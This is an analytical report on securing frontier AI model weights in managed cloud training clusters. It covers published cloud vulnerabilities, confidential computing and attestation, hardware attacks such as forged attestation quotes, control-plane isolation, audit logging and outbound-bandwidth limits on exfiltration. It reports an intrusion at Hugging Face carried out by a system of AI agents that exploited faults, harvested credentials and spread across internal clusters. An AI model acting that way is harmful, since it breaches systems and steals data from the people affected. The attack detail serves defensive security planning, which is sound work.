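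Unit 42 focused on an attacker replacing the uploaded model with a malicious file. The attacker had about two and a half seconds to make the swap before Google's systems read the file. When the victim deployed the model, the file ran the attacker's code and exposed a credential that could read other models. In the researchers' test environment, these included one complete model with its trained weights. The models were all in the same Google-run project, and Unit 42 does not claim that the credential gave access to other customers' models.

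An attacker who wanted only the uploaded weights would not have needed the swap or the credential, because the victim's own software had already put the model in the attacker's bucket. Of the cases here, this one offered the most direct route to a model's weights, and it required no break-in.

Unit 42 reported the flaw on March 5, 2026. Google added a random value to the bucket names on March 31 and an ownership check on April 15, in version 1.148.0 of the library. Customers have to install that version themselves. Unit 42 does not mention any misuse. A frontier developer would probably have specified its own bucket, but a small team there might not have when uploading a fine-tuned copy of the model for a quick test.

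### A real intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a real attack on the company, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 an intruder submitted a malicious dataset that used two faults in the company's data-processing software to run code on one of its machines. The intruder gained control of that machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and used them to enter several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend.

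The intruder was a system of AI agents, and Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events from their activity. At the time, the company did not know which model the agents used.

Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no sign that the intruder had tampered with its publicly available models, and confirmed that its container images and published software were clean. When it published its account on July 16, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It fixed the two faults, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and tightened admission control on its clusters.

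Hugging Face does not say who runs the control planes of those clusters or describe a break into a cloud provider's systems. The attack is relevant because it began on a single worker and spread to other clusters through stolen credentials, as several of the researchers' demonstrations had. AI developers would also find this entry point hard to close, because preparing a training run involves processing large amounts of data from outside the company, and a dedicated cluster does not make that data safer to open.

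### How far the public record can be trusted

All of these cases except the Hugging Face intrusion are researchers' demonstrations. Researchers normally stop once they have shown that an attack works, and they choose services they can afford to test. They can rent a single container for a few cents, but hardly any independent researchers can rent thousands of accelerators and examine the software that manages them. The managed layers used for frontier training may therefore have had less outside scrutiny than the cheaper services in these reports.

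Unit 42 and Wiz also belong to companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to dramatize their findings. The basic facts are still fairly solid, because the providers accepted most of the findings and changed their software. When the researchers and providers disagreed, as they did over managed Airflow, they disputed how serious the flaw was.

A provider may not need to announce a fault that it fixes in its own hosted service, so the number of public cases is a poor way to compare providers. Four of the cases here involve Microsoft and none involves AWS's own services, but that could easily reflect where a few research teams looked.

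"No known misuse" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it depends on someone having kept the right logs and read them. None of these reports describes the theft of a frontier model's weights. If someone stole weights through a managed layer, the developer would still have its own copy and might not notice. A state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet, and a provider or developer that found out might not announce it either. The lack of a public example is therefore little help in estimating how likely such theft is.

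### What a dedicated cluster removes

The table applies each case to a developer whose worker nodes serve no other customer.

| Case | Could a similar attack reach a dedicated cluster? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Yes, but not from another customer's container | The developer's own jobs can bring in a malicious image |
| Azurescape | Yes, if customers share a control plane | The victims already had separate virtual machines |
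| SAP AI Core | Partly | A separate cluster protects running jobs from other customers, but its software comes from SAP's common registries |
| Vertex AI service agents | Yes | The attacker uses permissions inside the developer's own project |
| AKS start-up tokens | Yes | The attack takes place entirely within one customer's cluster |
| Managed Airflow | Yes | The cluster was already dedicated, but its monitoring certificate was not |
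| Vertex AI model uploads | Yes | The attacker does not need access to any of the victim's machines |
| Hugging Face | Yes | The intruder came in through a dataset and used the company's own credentials |

Dedicated machines remove an attacker's easiest starting point, which is renting space on the victim's hardware and trying to break out of a container. This helps most against opportunistic attackers, who could otherwise try a newly published escape on every shared machine they could rent. The developer also no longer depends on the provider to patch such an escape before another tenant uses it. Dedicated machines are well worth paying for when the weights are valuable, and a developer that needs thousands of accelerators for months will usually reserve whole machines anyway.

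The services that every customer's cluster depends on remain shared. They identify users and programs, build and deliver software, and create, monitor and repair machines. A provider can hardly run a separate copy of all of these for each customer, and would probably maintain the copies less well if it tried. But it can give each cluster its own credentials for the shared services. Microsoft's Airflow service had separate clusters that used the same monitoring credentials, so an intruder in one cluster held a certificate that worked for all of them.

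A customer with two clusters from the same provider can partly check for this by comparing the certificates and tokens that the provider has installed in each. If the same one appears in both, the customer should find out what it gives access to and whether other customers' clusters also contain it. The comparison will not reveal credentials that the provider keeps on its own systems. To learn about those, the customer has to ask the provider which of its programs can act on more than one cluster, and whether each program uses a different credential for every customer.

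## Keeping the weights encrypted against the managed layer

Giving each cluster its own credentials limits how far an intruder can spread, but an intruder inside a developer's cluster can still read anything its managed layer can read. Encryption could protect the data from such an intruder, because the provider's software would have no key to decrypt the data it handled. The provider would still schedule and restart jobs and replace faulty machines.

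A developer can protect stored checkpoints from the managed layer by encrypting them with ordinary software. Protecting the weights during training is much harder because the accelerators have to do arithmetic on them, so it requires special hardware in both the CPU and the accelerators.

### Encrypting checkpoints inside the job

Customer-managed keys still let the provider's storage services decrypt a checkpoint. To prevent this, the training program can encrypt checkpoints before writing them to storage. It encrypts each checkpoint with a new random key, then encrypts that key with the developer's public key. The developer keeps the matching private key outside the provider's systems.

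Lustre and S3 then hold only encrypted data, so an attacker who forged a token for the checkpoint bucket, took over FSx's role or copied a disk snapshot could not read what they obtained.

Encrypting a checkpoint takes little time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that one processor core can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB a second with AES-GCM, a common encryption method. At that rate, if 1,000 machines share a 14 TB checkpoint, each can encrypt its 14 GB in about a second. AES-GCM also detects altered data, but the job still needs a trusted record of the latest step to detect whether someone has replaced the latest checkpoint with an older one.

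The difficulty comes when the job restarts and has to decrypt its last checkpoint. If an engineer must approve this with the private key, thousands of accelerators may sit idle overnight. If a key service releases the key automatically, it has to verify that the request comes from the real job. A service that relied on tokens signed by the cluster would also release the key to an attacker who controlled the API server.

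Encrypting checkpoints also doesn't protect the weights in a running job. Asad and Grunseid explain that on an ordinary machine, the weights are in plaintext in memory and on the links between chips. The hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the host's operating system and anyone with physical access could read them there. Asad and Grunseid describe inference (running a finished model), but training exposes the weights in the same way. An attacker with root on a worker node could copy the weights and the current checkpoint key.

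Even so, a developer with valuable weights should probably take this step first. It removes most of the ways to reach the weights through storage, and it works with any accelerator.

### How a key reaches a protected machine

NIST's draft *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026) describes confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a program is using it. The CPU decrypts the data only when it needs it for a calculation. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protects the data even if an attacker has compromised the operating system. On current servers, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

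The hardware can also sign a statement of what software it is running, which is called attestation. A key service can then base its decision on evidence from the machine instead of a token from the cluster. With Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The orchestrator chooses a worker node, and the host starts a confidential VM from an image that the developer has approved. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the host never receives. It also records a hash of the VM's starting software, called a measurement.
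2. The VM takes control of the machine's GPUs. Each GPU starts in its confidential mode and measures its own firmware.
3. A program in the VM creates a new key pair and gets a random number from the key service. The CPU signs a statement, which Intel calls a quote, that ties the measurement to the random number and the new public key.
4. Each GPU signs a report of its own configuration. *PAL*M* (2026), which describes this arrangement for TDX and Nvidia's H100, explains that the VM needs the report to confirm that the GPU has the expected configuration.
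5. The key service checks that genuine chips made the signatures, that their firmware is up to date, and that the measurements are on the developer's approved list. The random number shows that the quote is new.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the checkpoint key with the VM's public key and sends it. The host passes the message on but can't open it.

The training program then decrypts the checkpoint inside protected memory. If a machine fails at night, HyperPod or a similar service could start a replacement, which would go through the same steps without an engineer's approval, and the orchestrator would never hold the key.

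The developer has to run the key service somewhere the provider does not control. If the provider ran it, an attacker who took it over could skip the checks. The developer also has to trust the chipmakers, because they sign the evidence the service checks. Intel and Nvidia are independent of the cloud provider, but Google and Amazon design their own accelerators (TPUs and Trainium), so a developer using those would probably be relying on evidence signed by the same company it wanted protection from.

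Bradstock and Singh claim that special hardware in GKE's hypercluster keeps weights sealed even from Google's administrators. Whether this holds depends on who approves the code, releases the keys and signs the evidence. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, states that TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. The newsletter may be out of date, so a customer should ask Google which chips the claim covers.

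### The provider's agents inside the protected machine

A confidential VM uses encryption to protect the weights from software outside it. In managed Kubernetes, however, the kubelet usually runs inside the worker node's VM, so an attacker who controlled the API server could use the kubelet to read the weights even if the encryption worked as intended.

"Confidential nodes", a managed Kubernetes option that makes each worker node a confidential VM, can protect the weights from the physical host and its administrators. They don't protect the weights from the Kubernetes control plane unless the developer also restricts what the kubelet can do. Google announced confidential GKE nodes with H100 GPUs in May 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog.

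The open-source Confidential Containers project gives each pod its own confidential VM and leaves the kubelet outside it. An agent inside the VM checks the kubelet's requests against a policy, which the attestation also covers. The policy can be set to block requests to run commands in the container. A developer considering this setup would need to ask whether its provider supports it on machines with eight GPUs.

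Slurm has the same problem with slurmd, and HyperPod adds its health-monitoring and Systems Manager agents. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's design, notes that the confidential VM has full power to configure the GPU. Anything with root inside the VM could use that power. A developer therefore has to remove the provider's agents from the protected VM or strictly limit what they can do. Some of the provider's diagnostic and repair tools would then stop working.

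### What a hostile orchestrator can still do

The managed layer controls whether the job runs, even when its agents are shut out. An attacker who compromised it could stop the machines or delete the checkpoints. Encryption doesn't prevent this, so the developer needs a copy of its checkpoints elsewhere.

The attacker could also restore an old checkpoint, which would still decrypt correctly, or an old machine image. The old image may be more dangerous, because it could contain a flaw that the developer has since fixed. The key service should therefore stop accepting an image's measurement once the developer has replaced that image.

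A protected program still takes in training data and settings from outside, and the attacker could tamper with either. If the approved program sends debugging output to an address in its settings, the attacker might change that address and receive part of the model. The developer can prevent this by signing the settings and training data and having the program reject anything unsigned.

Finally, the attacker can observe sizes and timing. An attacker who sees a 14 TB checkpoint and guesses that the developer stores 14 bytes per parameter can estimate that the model has a trillion parameters. Patterns in network traffic might also show how the developer has divided the model among machines. This information could reveal some of the developer's training methods, but not the weights.

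### Which accelerators support it

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt the GPU's own memory or NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. To exchange data securely, GPUs have to send it through the host, which makes the H100 a poor choice for confidential training on several GPUs.

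The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, added encryption to NVLink. Nvidia says its HGX B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight GPUs working together. Sources disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* and Asad and Grunseid say it is. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, call for physical protection of accelerator memory "where data exists unencrypted during computation", but don't say which chips they mean. A developer worried about people with physical access should ask Nvidia for a precise answer.

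A frontier training run needs far more than eight GPUs. Its machines normally exchange data through GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU.

They did not measure how much this slows training, but judging from their other figures, the slowdown could be serious. In different tests, the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carried between 3.5 and about 10 GB a second. Training clusters often give each GPU a network connection of 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second. Sending traffic through the encrypted path could therefore reduce the speed of exchanges between machines to a fifth or less. The effect on the whole run would depend on how much of that communication the developer could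 overlap with calculation. Saving checkpoints would not be a problem, because with 8,000 GPUs each would send only 1.75 GB.

A newer standard, TDISP, should remove the detour by letting a GPU or network card join the confidential VM directly. According to Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, the device locks its security settings and reports any tampering to the VM. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to allow direct transfers between machines again, but the required hardware and drivers were not yet available for their system.

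VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin systems extend encryption across a whole rack, while AMD's competing Helios rack prioritizes open standards such as UALink, which connects accelerators. UALink's designers at first left security out of its specification, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing UALink*.

The protection available also depends on the provider. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only Microsoft and Google had H100s with confidential computing in production. A HyperPod customer should ask AWS whether it now offers an equivalent. Developers such as Anthropic also train on several kinds of chip, and elsiejang1 rightly points out that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip that handles them.

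### How much it slows the work

Asad and Grunseid provide the most detailed measurements. They ran each test with and without confidential computing on the same machine, which had eight B200 GPUs and Intel's TDX. The table gives their main results.

| Work | Model and set-up | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic, eight GPUs | 13% (13.95 to 15.8 seconds a step) |
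| Training | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic, eight GPUs | 24% (14.5 to 18.0 seconds) |
| Training | About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts, eight GPUs | 11% (2.16 to 2.40 seconds) |
| Inference | 229 billion parameters, mixture of experts, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference | The same model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Inference | The same model on eight GPUs, with short answers | 14% |
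| Inference | 8 billion parameters, one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |

A mixture of experts is a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The large slowdown in the last row comes mainly from software. In confidential mode, the GPU waited at every step while the host read back the latest token. When Asad and Grunseid moved that work into the background, the slowdown on one GPU typically fell to about 1% or less. Nvidia similarly reports inference at up to 98% of normal speed.

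Developers can't remove the training slowdown so easily. Asad and Grunseid attribute it entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs, because the arithmetic ran at normal speed. In tests of the links alone, encryption reduced bandwidth by about 10% to 18%. They report a 10% loss for two of these tests, but the speeds they list give losses of 13% and 16%.

With an overhead of 11% to 13%, a 90-day run would take about 100 days. For a frontier developer, that is expensive but probably bearable if it prevents the theft of the model. The 24% figure is less certain because training with 8-bit arithmetic was slower than with 16-bit even without encryption, which suggests that the 8-bit set-up was not well tuned.

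The researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if confidential computing appears to have little overhead, but they also publish unfavorable results. The more serious limitation is that each test ran on a single machine, so the figures exclude the slower exchange of data between machines, which could easily add more overhead than everything in the table. The researchers also did not measure the time attestation takes, and they warn that confidential mode turns off the tools engineers normally use to study a GPU's performance.

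### Attacks on the trusted hardware

In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats Intel's and AMD's protection by watching data travel between the processor and its memory. These processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. An attacker can therefore recognize repeated values and use them to work out secret keys.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system kernel. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. SecurityWeek explains that two slightly older attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the previous generation of memory.

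Chuang and colleagues extracted a key used to certify quotes from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could forge quotes that made any software appear to be running under protection. They also ran GPU work without protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation checks by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer.

Forged attestation quotes are a serious danger to attested key release because the attacker does not have to tamper with the developer's machines. They could buy a server, extract its attestation key, and use it to forge a quote to support a request for the checkpoint key. An intruder in the managed layer could supply the encrypted checkpoint and pass the request to the key service. The attacker could then decrypt the weights on the purchased server.

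The developer can prevent this by having the key service accept quotes only from processors on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues suggest either such a list or a check that the machine is in a secure data center. Providers often replace faulty machines, so someone has to add each new processor to the list. If the developer accepts whatever the provider's software reports, an attacker in the managed layer could add the purchased server, so the provider's technicians would have to confirm each new machine through a separate system.

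Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations. Both companies consider physical attacks outside what their products are meant to stop. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer that trusts its provider's buildings and technicians, but harder to accept for a developer worried about a state that could recruit one of those technicians.

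*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract the secret behind attestation on AMD's 2021 EPYC Milan processors using software alone. AMD gives a processor a different signing key for each firmware version, so that an update makes a stolen key useless. But someone with the underlying secret could calculate the key for any version, so updating would not help. The paper does not show that newer AMD processors have the same fault, but a key service should refuse to trust Milan machines.

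Earlier research had also found weaknesses that software could exploit. Unmitigated Risk lists several, including HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered a model's weights by observing changes in encrypted memory.

Flaws in CPUs matter even though most training happens on GPUs, because Nvidia's design relies on the CPU to protect the VM that controls the GPU. An attacker who breaks into that VM can read what the GPU produces. *GuardAIn* reports that nearly all proposed designs for protected accelerators depend on the CPU in this way. This dependence adds to the hardware and software that the developer has to trust.

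### Flaws in the approved code

Attestation identifies the software in the VM but does not show that the software is safe. If the approved image contains the PyTorch flaw that let a malicious checkpoint run code, an attacker who controls the storage could supply such a checkpoint. Its code would then run inside the protected VM, with access to the weights and the keys.

RAND therefore wanted protected machines to run only code that the developer had audited and signed in advance. That is realistic for inference, where the same program may run for months. Training code changes much more often and depends on large libraries. RAND judged in 2024 that popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they rely on so much other software. Researchers also want to inspect a model when a run goes wrong, and every tool for doing this gives an attacker another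 possible way to steal the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues raise a subtler problem they call composition attacks. An accelerator runs many small operations in sequence, and a hostile host might combine individually harmless ones into a harmful sequence. For example, the host could export the weights by using one approved operation to copy them to another part of memory and a second to send the contents of that part to the host for logging.

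They see two promising defenses. First, the accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the CPU. Second, the developer could merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data. The second defense would not require help from the chip's maker, but it would mean more work for the developer's engineers.

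### RAND's level 4 and the SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND placed confidential computing at SL4, the level meant to withstand standard operations by leading state institutions. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. But RAND described the technology for GPUs as "still nascent and not production-ready" and set three conditions for using it to protect weights.

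The first was protection against physical attacks, which GPU versions lacked in 2024. TEE.fail has since shown that such attacks on the CPUs these GPU versions depend on cost much less than people had assumed.

The second was that the key protecting the weights should never leave the protected hardware. A training job has to share its key with replacement machines, so it cannot confine the key to one VM. A developer could come close to meeting this condition by running the key service on protected hardware too and releasing the key only to other protected machines.

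RAND's third condition, written for inference, was that the hardware should run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses. A training job also has to output checkpoints and progress measurements, so the developer would need to encrypt the checkpoints and limit what the measurements could reveal.

Confidential inference has become practical since then, with encrypted links between eight GPUs and slowdowns of a few percent. Anthropic has published design principles for a confidential inference system that can protect users' data, the model's weights or both. In a survey that VentureBeat reported, 18% of respondents had confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it, but 84% had difficulty checking attestations. RAND's judgment still looks right for training across many machines, because the fast network path does not work in confidential mode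 on the systems that Asad and Grunseid tested.

The SL5 Standard sets a higher goal, which is for accelerators to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host, including its CPU. The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 as a preliminary draft in March 2026.

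Under the draft, data would reach the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator would block the host from the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and would encrypt the results before giving the host access again. The host could not override this, even with full privileges. Each accelerator would keep its keys in a secure component that the host cannot read, check the signature on all code before running it, and verify the identity of other accelerators before exchanging data with them. A compromised kubelet, slurmd or host operating system could still stop the job, but it would never handle the weights in plaintext.

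Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current products fall short. Blackwell relies on the CPU to isolate its memory and verify its code, and commercial chip makers still exclude physical attacks. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Because such features take years to develop, it advises developers to approach chip makers during hardware design.

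## Isolating the control plane and limiting outbound data

Accelerators that can keep weights secret from their host are probably years away, so developers also need precautions that work on today's clusters. Developers can make the managed layer harder to reach, divide its powers, run part of it themselves, and limit how much data leaves the cluster. These measures work best against an attacker who has stolen an account or broken into one component, and much less well against one who controls the software that enforces them.

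### Private connections to the API server

Anyone on the internet can try to connect to an API server that has a public address. The server still authenticates callers, but someone who stole an administrator's credential could use it from anywhere. With a private endpoint, only machines on the customer's own network can connect, so the thief would have to get into that network too. A private endpoint also protects the cluster from outsiders while the provider patches a flaw that can be exploited without a credential. EKS customers have to turn off the public endpoint as well as turn on the private one.

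The API server also opens connections of its own. An administrator can have it send new objects to an admission webhook, a separate program that approves, changes or rejects them. It may also fetch an outside identity provider's public keys to check users' tokens. On EKS, these connections used to leave through a network path that AWS manages, where the customer's firewall did not apply. In June, AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports customer-routed control plane egress* (2026) announced an option to send them through the customer's network.

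According to AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports control plane egress through your VPC*, this traffic then follows the customer's own routes and firewall rules. An attacker who steals an account that can register webhooks could register one at an outside address, and the API server would send it a copy of each new secret. With the new option, the customer's firewall could block that connection, and their network logs could record the attempt.

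The option gives less protection against someone who controls the API server's machine. AWS's software decides which traffic goes through the customer's network, and the path that AWS manages stays open for other parts of the control plane. That path also still carries some other traffic, including the requests EKS makes to AWS's token service when it checks a user's IAM identity. An intruder on the machine might be able to send data out over this path, and the customer could not see or block it.

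The headline of Cloud Native Now's *AWS Stretches Elastic Kubernetes Service to Full Private Networking* is therefore overstated. Kubernetes already requires encrypted connections to webhooks, so the article's suggestion that someone could forge webhook requests on a public network is also overstated. The benefit is that the customer can control where the requests go. According to Cloud Native Now, Microsoft and Google did not have the same gap, because Azure can place the API server's endpoint inside the customer's network and Google gives private clusters no public route out.

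The checkpoint bucket needs its own network rules, because private networking around the API server does not stop an attacker who has the cluster's signing key from reading the bucket.

AWS does not charge for the new option itself, though customers pay for any gateways and data transfer it requires. The larger burden is that customers must make sure the control plane can reach its webhooks and identity provider. If the customer's routing fails, a cluster that rejects any job its webhooks cannot check will stop accepting jobs. Customers also cannot turn the option off once they enable it on a cluster, so a developer should try it on a small one first.

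Isolation also has to include the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A BMC is a small computer inside a server that lets administrators restart or reconfigure the server remotely, even when its operating system is not running. An attacker who controlled the BMCs might be able to start worker nodes from different software without using Kubernetes or Slurm. Nvidia's *Security and Identity Management*, part of the company's requirements for AI clouds, calls for a restricted BMC network that administrators can enter only through one hardened machine. It also requires providers to keep API servers off the public internet by default. Customers of large clouds normally cannot inspect the BMC network, so they have to ask the provider how it is isolated.

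The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) goes much further and prohibits any connection between the protected network and an outside one. A control plane on the provider's ordinary network could not command machines inside the protected network. The provider would have to install a separate copy there and find a way to deliver updates without an outside connection. Every repair would be slower, and the provider would have to maintain that copy separately from the ones its other customers use.

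### Separate identities and two-person approval

In some clusters, one administrator's account can start jobs, read the checkpoint bucket and change the logging settings, so anyone who steals that account can do all three. A developer can divide these powers by denying the account that submits jobs permission to read the bucket, giving the training job its own identity, and having a different team control the encryption keys.

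This division is easy to defeat inside Kubernetes, where an attacker who controls the job-submission account could start a pod under the training job's identity. Access to the weights therefore has to depend on something the orchestrator cannot grant, such as a decryption key held by an outside service that checks each machine's attestation.

The developer can require two people to approve the most sensitive actions. At SL3, RAND asks that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, with no way to force a change through. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy of the full weights. SL4 adds a delay of about 24 hours before a change to the code that handles access to the weights takes effect, so that an attacker who takes over two employees' computers overnight cannot propose and approve a change before anyone else sees it.

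Software can enforce two-person approval, but an attacker who controls that software can skip it. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest splitting the secret itself. To split an encryption key K, the developer generates a random number A of the same length and calculates

B = K ⊕ A

where ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. One person keeps A and the other keeps B. Combining them gives back the key, since A ⊕ B = K, but either half alone reveals nothing about it. An intruder in the managed layer could not use K until both people had supplied their halves. Once K was in a worker node's memory, though, an intruder with root there could copy it.

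Two-person approval is a good defense against a bribed employee or a single stolen account, but it is impractical for restarts of a training job, which may happen many times a week at any hour. The two people can instead approve the software image in advance and let the key service release the key to any attested machine that runs it.

The 24-hour delay is harder to accommodate. If a fault in the protected code stopped a job on 8,000 GPUs, waiting a day to install a fix would waste 192,000 GPU-hours. A developer would therefore want to keep that code small and change it rarely. Training code changes often and has to read the weights, so separating it from the protected code would take substantial engineering work.

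For SL3, RAND also suggests that at most 100 people have access to the weights through an interface that restricts output, 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies. Some of its experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others thought that was unnecessary or unworkable.

Another SL3 rule is harder for customers of a managed layer to meet: "No third-party service has access to the weights." HyperPod can run code as root on the machines that hold the weights, so a strict reading would exclude it. But RAND also allows weights at SL3 to be on a cloud provider's network if that network is reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work. The most sensible interpretation is that the provider may supply the hardware, but its services should not be able to read the weights.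 Very few managed training clusters could meet that condition today.

### Audit logs the managed layer cannot change

Copying audit logs out of the managed layer protects the entries written before an attacker took over the API server. The developer should send these logs, along with the storage service, key service and network logs, to a separate account or company, using a credential that can add entries but not delete or change them.

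At SL2, RAND calls for logs that nobody can edit. At SL4, it calls for hardware to enforce this, such as a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The logs pass through the diode to an isolated network, and an intruder in the cluster has no return path to change them. The receiving network must have no way to send data out, or the log connection would become a route for stealing weights.

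Logs only help if the developer keeps them long enough. Nvidia requires providers to keep audit logs for at least 30 days and make them available to authorized "platform operators". This requirement does not guarantee the customer a copy or protect the logs from someone who has compromised the provider. Thirty days is also too short to investigate a slow theft. If a provider kept logs for only 30 days and someone copied a model gradually over six months, the records of the first five months would be gone by the end. Storing logs for a year or more costs little compared with a frontier training run.

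Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* summarizes TS 104 033, a 2026 specification from the European standards body ETSI. The specification calls for logs that resist alteration and deletion, and it prohibits remote access to root-level accounts. HyperPod's default login through Systems Manager opens a root session, which appears to conflict with the prohibition on remote root access.

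### Running one's own control plane

A developer can rent machines and install Kubernetes on them itself. The developer then runs the API server, etcd, admission control and the audit log, and holds the cluster's signing keys. An attacker who broke into EKS or GKE would gain no authority over that cluster, and the provider's Kubernetes engineers could not use their administrative interfaces to enter it.

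The provider would still own the computers, the network and often the storage. If the developer rents virtual machines, it also depends on the provider's hypervisor to protect the API server's memory. The cloud's identity service still controls who can create machines and read storage buckets. An attacker who took over that service could download the checkpoints without going through the developer's control plane.

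The developer also needs someone to replace faulty worker nodes. Running its own API server closes one route to the weights, but keeping a managed repair service that can run code as root on those nodes leaves an equally good one open. Taking over the control plane is therefore most useful when the developer also builds its own machine images and controls what the provider's agents can do. The developer could make the signing keys harder for the provider to read by running the control plane in a confidential VM or on computers in its own building.

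The main argument against a developer running its own control plane is that a large provider would probably patch and monitor it better. AWS and Google have also rebuilt parts of Kubernetes for very large clusters, while the standard version supports about 5,000 nodes. A developer that wanted to run 50,000 nodes itself would have to do similar engineering or split them into smaller clusters.

RAND agrees with this argument for small and medium-sized organizations. It warns that at SL1 and SL2, a company that builds its own security systems is more likely to add flaws than remove them. From SL3 upward, it considers custom work worthwhile, provided the company builds on established software. But it expects a much larger security team, with at least two dozen people at SL3 and about 100 at SL4. The team would have to install critical updates on production systems within seven days. A developer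 that can't meet that deadline would probably make its cluster less secure by leaving the managed service.

*Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 Nodes* (2021) describes a large cluster run this way, with OpenAI operating its own API servers and etcd on dedicated machines. Some companies, however, are moving from self-managed to provider-managed Kubernetes. AWS reports that many customers need private connections to their identity provider before they can switch, which its new network option provides. AWS benefits when they do, but their willingness to switch suggests that running Kubernetes is a burden even for large organizations.

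One advantage a developer has over a provider is that it can leave out features. A managed service has to support what thousands of customers want, but a cluster that runs one training job needs few of those features, and each one the developer omits is one less place for an attacker to find a flaw. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that developers would have to simplify their systems radically to reach SL5. A developer that copied all of EKS's features onto rented machines would lose this advantage.

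None of the standards compared below requires developers to run their own control planes. The SL5 Standard comes closest, because its isolated network excludes a control plane hosted elsewhere. Developers preparing for SL4 or SL5 attackers are probably better off running a small control plane themselves if they can afford the team. Most others should stay with the provider and focus on limiting its access to their checkpoints.

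### How long it takes to copy a model

All the measures so far try to keep attackers away from the weights. An outbound limit assumes that someone has reached them and tries to make the copying too slow to be useful. The time needed is

time = size in bits ÷ bits sent per second

The trillion-parameter model's weights take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, copying them takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The table also shows a smaller copy that stores each weight in 4 bits. RAND recommends planning for such copies, because a model often still works well at that precision.

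| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 TB | Time to copy a 4-bit version (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |
| 25 kbit/s | About 20 years | About 5 years |

At 10 Gbit/s, the theft could finish before an engineer read the first alert. At 100 Mbit/s, a security team that watched its alerts over the weekend would have a chance to stop it. At 1 Mbit/s, the thief would have to stay undetected for weeks or months, by which time the developer might have a better model.

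The last row roughly matches RAND's suggestion for SL4 that all connections together carry no more than 5% of the weights' size in a year. For a 2 TB model, this is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kbit/s. For SL3, RAND lists a limit of 1% a year as one option, but only for researchers who run their own code on the weights.

A thief may not need the whole model. RAND notes that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model's weights could be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to calculate the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. If 0.2 TB were enough, copying it at 1 Mbit/s would take about 19 days.

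Outbound limits do almost nothing to protect smaller secrets. At 1 Mbit/s, ten megabytes of training code would leave in 80 seconds, and an encryption key would leave almost instantly. If a developer stores encrypted checkpoints outside the limited network, an intruder on a worker node could send out the key, and an accomplice could then download the encrypted checkpoint from the storage service at full speed. The limit therefore has to cover every place where someone could copy the weights, encrypted or not.

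### Where to enforce the limit

If a developer limits outbound data with a firewall program on each worker node, an intruder with root on a node can turn that node's firewall off. An attacker who controls the Kubernetes API server can delete a network policy. The cloud's own firewall is outside the node, so it would stop an intruder who had taken over only that machine, but not one who had stolen the network administrator's account or compromised the provider's network service.

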